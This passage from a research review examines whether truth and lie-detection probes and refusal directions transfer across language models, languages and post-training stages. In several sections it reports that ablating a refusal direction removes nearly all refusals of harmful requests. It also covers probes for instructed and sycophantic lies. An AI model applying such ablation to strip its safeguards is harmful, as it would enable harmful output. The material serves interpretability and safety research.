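v₁a₁/|a₁| + v₂a₂/|a₂| + … + v₄₈a₄₈/|a₄₈|

The probe keeps its weights when applied to a second model, but uses that model's own anchors. These anchors are neutral, so they do not introduce the contrast between lies and honest answers into the map. A fitted map can introduce that contrast if its data include it.

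Nyoma used 24 facts and three models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B. Training on one model and testing on another gave an average AUROC of 0.933 across the six ordered pairs, with a range of 0.87 to 0.98. Nyoma then changed the kind of lie as well, training on the fiction game and testing on a bluffing game, or the reverse. In the bluffing game, the model had to make the user believe something false. The average AUROC between models fell to 0.821. This is better evidence than the perfect scores across languages, because the two games have different wording. However, both games' prompts ask the model to play a game, and the honest prompts do not.

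Transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 held up after filler was added to the honest prompts to match prompt lengths, with AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.90. The third family, Phi-3, failed this control. Transfer with Phi-3 collapsed or reversed, and the AUROC from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to almost 0. The filler had apparently moved Phi-3's activations more than the lie had. Nyoma does not settle whether the original result depended on length or Phi-3 reacts unusually to filler.

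The paper's main measure avoids directions altogether. Nyoma arranges the activations for a prompt in a matrix and calculates its singular values σ_i, which describe how much it varies along each of its main axes. The "residual rank" is the share left after the eight largest:

RR = 1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈) / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

Rotation leaves singular values unchanged, so this measure also needs no map between models. It was higher for lies than for honest answers to the same questions, by a factor of 1.4 in Qwen and 2.6 in Phi-3. But longer prompts also raise it, and padding the honest prompts reduced the factor from 1.49 to 1.33 on 20 facts in Qwen2.5-1.5B. This is another rediscovery. It shows that prompts for lies produce more varied activations in both families, but it doesn't show that the families share a direction for lying.

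### Attention heads within a lineage

Models descended from the same base model are easier to compare, because they start from the same weights. Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Stays in the Family*, gave models a passage, a question and an answer that was either right or made up. They trained a separate probe on each attention head's output to tell the right answers from the made-up ones, and they call the probe's accuracy the head's Truth Score. The score measures how well a head's output indicates whether an answer fits the passage, which is narrower than truth in general.

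The researchers then compared the scores of corresponding heads in related models. Vicuna-7B is a chat model made from Llama 2, and the LLaVA models add image input to Vicuna. Within this family and the Qwen2.5 family, the correlations were about 0.77 to 0.98. When the researchers used different data for each model, the correlations between Vicuna and the LLaVA models were still 0.51 to 0.64, compared with 0.04 to 0.08 between Vicuna and the unrelated Mistral-7B. Further training had barely changed the weights of the heads, which would explain why the scores stayed similar.

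The correlation with Mistral could be low even if the two families represent truthfulness in the same way. Heads have no natural order within a layer, so the fifth head in one model need not correspond to the fifth in another. Suppose two models each have three heads, with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 in one and 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9 in the other. The scores differ only in their order, but their correlation is −0.5.

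Choi and colleagues tried to correct for differences in orientation by fitting a rotation from Vicuna's probes to Mistral's. When they scored Mistral's heads with the rotated probes, the correlation with Mistral's own Truth Scores rose from 0.10 to 0.31. They take this as a sign that the two families partly share a representation of truthfulness. The evidence is modest, because a correlation of 0.31 accounts for only about 10% of the variation and the rotation still pairs heads by position. They also fitted the rotation to Mistral's own trained probes, so some improvement was likely in any case. They do not report a rotation fitted to the same probes in shuffled order, which would have shown how much improvement to expect from the fitting alone.

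The scores have some practical use within a model family. Choi and colleagues strengthened the output of high-scoring heads and weakened that of low-scoring ones. When they did this in LLaVA-1.5 using scores from Vicuna, the share of image captions that mentioned an object not in the picture fell from 23.0% to 17.4%.

Their results on text are less convincing. With scores from Llama 2, Vicuna's accuracy at telling right answers from made-up ones rose from 38.9% to 48.5%, still below the 50% expected from guessing. The precision and recall they report imply that the share of answers Vicuna labeled positive rose from about 21% to 70%. The scores may have changed which verdict Vicuna preferred more than they changed its ability to judge.

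### A PolyRefuse for truth

An experiment to match PolyRefuse would take the same true and false statements in a dozen or more languages, find a truth direction in each language, and test each direction unchanged in all the others. Half the statements in each language should be negated so that t_P cancels. Each fact should be in the same set, training or test, in every language, as in Ahmad and colleagues' data, so that a probe cannot succeed by memorizing names. The test should also cover every layer, since a direction can reverse on negated sentences at one layer and classify them correctly at another.

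No one seems to have published this experiment for truth, but *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) reports a similar one for grammar. It trains probes in 17 languages to tell correct from incorrect subject–verb agreement, and tests both the probes and steering directions on every ordered pair of languages. It also shows why a probe must work in its own language before it is tested on others. Probes in four of the languages did no better than chance, and without those languages, grammatical differences explained half as much of the variation in transfer. A truth probe trained in Yoruba might likewise fail because the model has not learned the facts in Yoruba.

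To match Wang and colleagues' study fully, researchers would also need to intervene on the model. They would add the English truth direction while the model judges false statements in Thai, and check whether it starts to call them true. As controls, they would add a random direction of the same length and, separately, a direction for likely text, because Marks and Tegmark found that a likely-text direction can change a model's answer almost as much as a truth direction.

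A comparable test across model families would map the truth direction t_G from Llama to Gemma with a rotation fitted on text unrelated to truth, then evaluate it on statements about new topics. The closest existing test is Nyoma's, which uses anchor prompts, but it involves instructed lies instead of true and false statements.

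## Both directions before and after post-training

Testing a direction from a base model in its post-trained version, or the reverse, gives a clue to when the direction formed. It probably formed during pre-training if it works in both models, and during post-training if it works only in the post-trained model.

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) tested truth and refusal directions in the same models. They mainly compared three versions of Llama-3.1-8B: the base model, Meta's Instruct model, and a model that the open Tulu project trained on example responses, a method called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They used both kinds of direction to change the models' behaviour.

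### Truth carries over

Du and colleagues computed each truth direction as a difference in means over statements on five topics, then tested it on a sixth. The table compares the Instruct model's own direction with the base model's direction, both used on the Instruct model.

| Test topic | Accuracy, own direction | Accuracy, base direction | Steering effect, own direction | Steering effect, base direction |
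|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 94.65% | 95.91% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish translations | 95.18% | 98.94% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors | 88.73% | 92.18% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Animals | 98.75% | 96.46% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Chemical elements | 96.18% | 95.13% | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Scientific facts | 82.47% | 80.86% | 0.62 | 0.66 |

To measure steering, they asked the model to judge statements by replying TRUE or FALSE. Let d be the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) for a set of false statements. The steering effect is the share of the possible increase that adding the direction achieves:

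effect = (d after − d before) / (1 − d before)

For example, if d rises from −0.9 to 0.8, the effect is 1.7 / 1.9, or 0.89. For true statements, they steered the opposite way and measured the fall in d. The base model's direction steered the Instruct model slightly better than the Instruct model's own direction on five of the six topics. Results were similar for the SFT model and Mistral-7B.

Post-training may even make the base direction more useful. The direction classified statements about cities with 81% accuracy in the base model and 96% in the Instruct model. On the other five topics, accuracy changed by less than four percentage points.

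But the direction that survives post-training may not be a general truth direction. None of the six topics consists of negated statements, and Du and colleagues worked at layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found that the general and polarity-sensitive directions are about equally strong in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At that layer, the difference in means between true and false affirmative statements mixes the two directions. The experiment therefore shows that the mixture survives, but not whether post-training changes how the model handles negation.

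### Refusal mostly does not

For refusal, Du and colleagues compared harmful requests from AdvBench with ordinary instructions from Alpaca. They tested each direction on 100 prompts of each kind and counted an answer as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot".

| Model | Direction used | Harmful prompts refused after ablation | Harmless prompts refused after addition |
|---|---|---|---|
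| Base | None | 21% | 1% |
| Base | Base | 17% | 59% |
| SFT | None | 99% | 1% |
| SFT | SFT | 79% | 100% |
| SFT | Base | 99% | 85% |
| Instruct | None | 98% | 0% |
| Instruct | Instruct | 1% | 100% |
| Instruct | SFT | 36% | 98% |
| Instruct | Base | 95% | 8% |

The Instruct model's own direction controls its refusals almost completely, while the base direction has almost no effect on them. The SFT model is a partial exception, because adding the base direction made it refuse 85% of harmless prompts, a higher rate than the same change produced in the base model. When the base direction was ablated, however, the SFT model still refused 99% of harmful prompts. This ablation result is hard to interpret, because even ablating the SFT model's own direction lowered that rate only to 79%.

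Du and colleagues suggest that the SFT model is more inclined to refuse, and that later training on preferences between answers reduced this tendency in the Instruct model. They cannot isolate the effect of preference training from their data, because the Tulu project and Meta trained the two models separately on different data. Despite the separate training, the SFT direction cut the Instruct model's refusals from 98% to 36%, so two training programmes that started from the same base model produced overlapping refusal directions.

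They also tested two other pairs of models and concluded that neither base direction transfers successfully. In Gemma-2-9B, ablating the base direction lowered refusals of harmful prompts only from 98% to 87%, while ablating the model's own direction lowered them to 0%. But in Qwen-1.5-0.5B, ablating the base direction lowered them from 85% to 13%, close to the 4% reached with the model's own direction. Adding the base direction made Qwen refuse 27% of harmless prompts and Gemma 9%, compared with 68% and 75% for their own directions. Post-training therefore seems to change the refusal direction substantially in Llama and Gemma but much less in this small Qwen model.

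### Base models refuse too

Du and colleagues say that refusal directions transfer from post-trained models to base models but not the other way. Their refusal results cover only transfer from base to post-trained models. The evidence for transfer from post-trained to base models comes from *Base LLMs Refuse Too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024), which studied Qwen-1.5-0.5B, Gemma-2-9B and LLaMA 1 7B, along with a chat version of each.

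The three base models refused an average of 48% of harmful requests, while the chat models refused 90%. Both groups refused about 3% of harmless ones. Adding a refusal direction from the chat model made the base models refuse far more often. Ablating the direction almost eliminated refusals in the Qwen and Gemma base models. Kissane and colleagues conclude that chat training strengthens a mechanism these two models already had.

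A base model could have learned to refuse from ChatGPT's answers, which have spread across the web since its release in November 2022. LLaMA 1's web data predates that release, yet the model still refused about half of the harmful requests, though in short, blunt statements unlike those of its chat version, Vicuna. Adding the base model's own direction often produced replies that it did not understand or was unable to help. Ablation did not work in the LLaMA 1 base model, and in Vicuna it worked with Vicuna's direction but not with the base model's.

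The label "base model" is also unclear, because developers may filter pre-training data or add synthetic text. Kissane and colleagues listed this as a limitation for Qwen and Gemma after a reader pointed it out. A follow-up check in the comments used Pythia-12B, which was trained on a public collection of text. It refused 13% of harmful requests, and 100% when the prompt first described a helpful and polite assistant, though many of those refusals were claims of inability. Base models may therefore refuse partly because they are predicting what an assistant would say.

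### Why transfer might run only one way

In Gemma, the chat direction works in the base model, but the base direction barely works in the chat model. The results could differ this way if post-training adds a new refusal signal to an existing one, even though both tests compare the same two directions.

Suppose a toy base model refuses when an activation's first coordinate exceeds 3. Harmful prompts are at (4, 0) and harmless ones at (0, 0), so its refusal direction is (4, 0). Post-training adds a second signal that moves harmful prompts to (4, 6), so the chat model's refusal direction is (4, 6). The chat model refuses when the two coordinates sum to more than 5.

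| Test | Resulting activation | Value the model uses | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate the base direction in the chat model, harmful prompt | (0, 6) | 6 | Refuses |
| Add the base direction in the chat model, harmless prompt | (4, 0) | 4 | Answers |
| Ablate the chat direction in the base model, harmful prompt | (2.8, −1.8) | 2.8 | Answers |
| Add the chat direction in the base model, harmless prompt | (4, 6) | 4 | Refuses |

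The chat direction works in both models because it contains both the old and new signals. The base direction fails in the chat model because the new signal is strong enough to cause refusals on its own. Lowering the chat model's threshold from 5 to 3.5 also reproduces the exception in Du and colleagues' SFT model, where adding the base direction causes refusals but ablating it does not prevent them.

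The toy example fits Llama less well than Gemma. The two directions in the example have a cosine similarity of 0.55, but Du and colleagues describe the similarity between Llama's base and post-trained directions as very low.

Factual knowledge showed the opposite asymmetry. Du and colleagues copied activations for true statements into a model that was processing false ones. Copying from the base model to a post-trained one almost always changed the verdict, but copying in the other direction often did not. The post-trained models could still use the base model's representations of facts, but had also developed new ones that the base model could not use.

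### Is the base direction a poor estimate?

Base Llama refuses only 21% of harmful prompts, so the difference in means might miss the direction the model uses for refusal. Ivanova's Bashkir direction may have failed for a similar reason. Choosing among candidate directions is also unreliable when there are few refusals to remove. Ablating the chosen direction lowered refusals by only four prompts in 100, which could be chance.

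However, adding the direction raised the base model's refusals of harmless prompts from 1% to 59%, so it is not pure noise. Du and colleagues used 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts for every model, so the base estimate did not come from a smaller sample. The bigger problem is that the base model may have refused few of the harmful prompts. If it refused them at the same rate as the test prompts, it would have answered about 101 of the 128, and the difference in means would mostly reflect harmfulness, with only a little refusal.

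A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose harmfulness moves an activation by h along one axis, refusing moves it by f along a perpendicular axis, and the model refuses a share p of the harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones. The difference in means is then

r = (h, pf)

p is 0.21 for the base model and 0.98 for the Instruct model. If h and f are the same in both models, the angle between the two directions is at most about 40 degrees (a cosine of 0.76), which occurs when f is about 2.2 times h. The base model's low refusal rate alone therefore cannot explain a cosine close to zero. Either post-training changed how Llama represents harmfulness or refusal, or the two directions differ for some other reason.

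One such reason is that the base and Instruct models received their requests in different templates, and their directions came from different token positions. Zhao and colleagues found that activations track harmfulness at the end of a request and refusal at the template tokens after it, so different positions could produce different directions even if post-training changed nothing. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because both Gemma directions came from the same layer and position, and the base direction still failed in the post-trained model.

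Researchers could test the estimate directly by computing the Instruct model's direction from a set of harmful prompts of which it refuses only 21%. If that direction still controlled the model's refusals, the base model's low refusal rate would not explain why its direction fails.

### Sycophantic lying moves away from other falsehoods

Post-training changes how models represent some aspects of truth. Ying and colleagues trained probes on other kinds of truth and tested them on sycophantic lies, in which a model abandons its original answer to agree with a supposed expert. The probes had an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. In the chat versions, it fell to 0.62 for the 70B model and 0.59 for the 8B model. The probe directions for sycophancy and for other kinds of truth were also less similar in the chat models.

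This is consistent with Du and colleagues' result. They took a direction from one model and used it in another, whereas Ying and colleagues trained and tested each probe within a single model. Post-training can leave the direction for simple facts unchanged while moving the direction for sycophantic lying away from it. The claim that post-training preserves the truth direction is therefore well supported for short factual statements, but not for everything a lie detector would need to catch.

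Ying and colleagues suggest that the change may explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models, but sycophancy could also cause the change. A chat model that has learned to defer to experts may treat agreement as the appropriate answer, so switching its answer to agree with them would have less in common with stating a falsehood. If moving the two directions back together reduced sycophancy, that would be evidence for Ying and colleagues' explanation.

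The size of the drop also depends on how they trained the probes. In two pairs of Qwen models, the drop appeared only when they used a stronger penalty on large probe weights (regularisation) than in their main experiments. Even in the base models, an AUROC of 0.74 is too low for a reliable detector, so post-training weakened an already weak connection.

### Four explanations and what they predict

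Four explanations could account for the difference between the truth and refusal directions. They are partly compatible, but researchers could test each one's predictions separately.

| Explanation | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Models learn truth from many kinds of text and refusal from narrow training | Truth directions form during pre-training and differ between kinds of text. The refusal direction forms mainly during post-training and depends on its data and method. |
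| Post-training attaches refusal to a harm concept that languages already share | A harmfulness direction works across languages in the base model. Safety training in English carries over to other languages to the extent that the model recognises harm in them. |
| Refusal is a decision about output, and truth is a property of content | Other decisions about how to answer transfer as widely as refusal. Other properties of content, including harmfulness, transfer as unevenly as truth. |
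| The tests create the difference | Much of the difference disappears when researchers test both concepts with the same kinds of prompts and measurements. |

### Learning truth from text

Pre-training text isn't labelled as true or false, so it is not obvious why a base model would have a truth direction. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose that it arises because false statements tend to appear near other false statements. For example, a page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to say that the Earth is flat. A model that detects the first falsehood can therefore predict the next sentence better.

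They tested the idea by training small transformers on sequences with two facts each, such as a country's capital followed by a person's nationality. In a share ρ of the sequences, both facts were correct. In the rest, random answers replaced both. When there are many possible answers, knowing which kind of sequence it is reading improves the model's prediction of the second answer by

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ) bits

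The uncertainty about whether a sequence is correct is 1 bit when half the sequences are correct and only 0.08 bits when 99% are. The models learned to separate true from false sequences along a line even when 99% were correct. They memorised the facts first and developed the truth direction later.

In the simplest version, Ravfogel and colleagues worked out how the model does this. It retrieves the answer it memorised and subtracts the answer it just read. If the two match, they largely cancel and leave a shorter activation. The model then rescales all activations to the same length, which turns the difference in length into a difference in direction. The rescaling also makes the model more confident about the second answer when the first was correct. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that without it, no straight boundary could separate true from false in this model.

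This explains how a truth direction could form without anyone teaching the model about truth. "True" here means only the answer that appears most often in training, so a model could also learn to treat a common misconception as true. The toy model does not show that a single direction would form for many kinds of fact, which is the main question about transfer between topics. If each kind of text produced its own direction, and some of these overlapped, the result would look much like the mixture of general and specific directions that Ying and colleagues describe.

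The evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is thin. Ravfogel and colleagues used a collection of news articles in which annotators labelled events as certainly true or certainly false. Two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict (0.09% against 0.044%). But these labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so an article that correctly reports two cancelled meetings would count as a cluster of falsehoods.

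If their account is right, the truth direction should appear in a large model's pre-training checkpoints (versions saved at different points in training) only after the model has learned the relevant facts. Testing probes on new topics at each checkpoint would also show whether general truth directions form before or after specific ones.

### Learning refusal from repeated openings

*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) gives more direct evidence on when refusal directions form. It compares released versions of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, from the base model through SFT and several later stages. The base model seldom refused, and its difference in means had almost no effect on refusal. After SFT, the model refused nearly all the harmful prompts and had a working refusal direction. Directions from the later versions stayed closely aligned with the final one, though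 ablating them had a larger effect than ablating the SFT direction. The later stages apparently kept the direction that SFT introduced.

Labunets traces the direction partly to the first word of the refusals in the training data. When a model learns to begin an answer with a word r, training changes its last-layer activation in the direction

w_r − (p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + …)

where each w is the vector the model uses to score a word as its next token, and each p is the probability it currently gives that word. If every refusal begins with "I", every example pushes towards the same w_r. With many different openings, the examples push in different directions.

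Stable rank measures how concentrated these pushes are. For a table that records only the first word of each refusal, it equals 1 divided by the share of the most common word. It is 1 if every refusal starts with the same word and 4 if the refusals are split evenly among four words. Labunets found stable ranks of about 1 to 3 for the model's activations on harmful prompts, measured relative to benign ones. With 60 prompts, the stable rank could have been as high as 60. It rose when he trained the model to refuse chemistry questions with up to 16 different openings. One refusal direction therefore seems to dominate partly because many refusals in the training data start the same way.

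The opening word is unlikely to fully explain the refusal direction. At the layer where Labunets found that direction, its average cosine similarity with the main axis of the simulated training changes was only 0.56. Wang and colleagues found that refusal directions transfer between languages whose refusals begin with different words, such as "I" and "Ich". If the direction represented only an English opening, it should not work in German. The model may instead represent the start of a refusal in a form that it later turns into words in each language.

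### How much the training method matters

If refusal comes mainly from narrow training, changing that training should change the refusal direction. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) tested this by training the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways: ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT), SFT with added written reasoning about whether each request was harmful, and ORPO, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

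Each method moved the refusal direction away from the base model's, and the three resulting directions also differed from one another. The SFT and ORPO directions were more similar to each other than to the one from training with reasoning. In Gemma, the cosine similarity between the SFT and ORPO directions fell only from 0.8 to 0.72 in the later layers, so different methods can produce substantially overlapping directions. ORPO needs pairs of answers, so it used a different set of examples, which may explain part of its difference from the others.

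Training can also produce several refusal directions instead of one. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) introduces a training method and identifies refusal directions at different stages of training. In the final versions of three models, seven or eight of these directions were still more active on harmful prompts than on benign ones. Added one at a time, four to six directions per model caused the model to refuse more than 20% of benign prompts.

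Pre-training can also affect refusal in ways that are not visible after SFT. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares six models that differed in the last part of pre-training. They refused harmful requests at similar rates after SFT, then diverged when they all received the same preference training. The experiment measured behaviour, not directions, but together with the refusals in base models, it counts against the idea that safety training creates refusal from nothing.

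### Attaching refusal to harm

Narrow safety training might still produce a refusal direction that works in many languages if it connects refusal to a concept of harm that the base model already has. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that such concepts date from pre-training. When they copied activations between harmful and harmless prompts, even the first layer affected refusal in eight of their nine trained models. However, this shows only where the trained models process the relevant information. Post-training could have changed that layer too, so confirming the suggestion would require finding the same information in the base models.

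The overlap between the Tulu and Meta models' refusal directions fits this explanation better, because two separate training programmes would be more likely to produce similar directions if both used a harm concept already in the base model. The low similarity between Llama's base and post-trained directions is evidence against the explanation. By the calculation above, two directions that share an unchanged harm component should have a cosine of at least 0.76, though differences in prompts and token positions could lower the measured value.

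Results across languages are also mixed. Krasnodębska and colleagues found that safety training in English alone did not make models reliably safe in other European languages. This could happen even if the languages share a concept of harm, provided that harmful prompts score lower outside English, as Aziz and colleagues found in lower-resource languages. To test this explanation, researchers could use English prompts to find a harmfulness direction in a base model, then use it to classify matched harmful and harmless prompts in other languages, such as Thai. They could then train the model to refuse in English only and check whether refusals increased more in languages where the base model recognised harm better. If refusal transferred well to a language in which the base model recognised harm poorly, that would be evidence that the languages share something other than harm.

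### Deciding how to answer

Truth and refusal may also behave differently because they have different roles in the model. A model must settle on a kind of response before it answers, and refusal is an option in any language and on any topic. Many different reasons for refusing can lead to the same first words. Whether a statement is true depends on its content, and checking a country's capital takes different information from checking a sum. A direction close to the choice to refuse should therefore transfer more widely than one that depends on how the model reached its judgment.

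This would also explain Du and colleagues' results, since post-training changes how a model responds more than what it knows. It also fits some experiments on truth. Ahmad and colleagues found that the fixed direction for replying TRUE or FALSE worked in all eight languages, and Poulis and colleagues found that truth probes transferred better when the model was about to give a verdict. Truth directions can therefore transfer more like refusal directions when the probe is applied close to the point where the model answers.

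Post-training should change the refusal direction more than the truth direction, either because refusal is learned from narrower training or because it plays a role in output. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to test a decision about output that models learn from broad pre-training, such as which language to continue a text in. If the direction for that decision stayed the same after post-training, breadth of training would be the better explanation. If it changed as much as the refusal direction, the role in output would matter more. Researchers could also run the reverse experiment by teaching a model a new property of content from a narrow set of examples and checking whether the direction for that property transfers as widely as refusal does.

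### Making the tests match

Du and colleagues steered models with both kinds of direction, and in Llama only the truth direction kept its full effect after post-training. The choice of measurement therefore cannot explain all of their result, but other differences between the tests might contribute. The truth experiments gave the base and post-trained models the same short statements and asked for one of two words, while the refusal experiments used different templates and judged the opening of a free response. The truth prompts also included four worked examples that showed the base model how to reply, but nothing in the refusal prompts showed it how to refuse.

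A closer comparison would give the base and post-trained models the same requests and ask them to reply HARMFUL or HARMLESS after a few examples. Researchers could then compute a harmfulness direction in each model, test it in the other, and use it to steer the replies, as Du and colleagues did with TRUE and FALSE. If the base direction worked as well as the post-trained one, the contrast would be between recognising something and acting on it, not between truth and harm. The base model's truth direction should also be tested on a harder case, such as a chat model's sycophantic lies, where Ying and colleagues' results suggest it would do much worse than it does on statements about cities.
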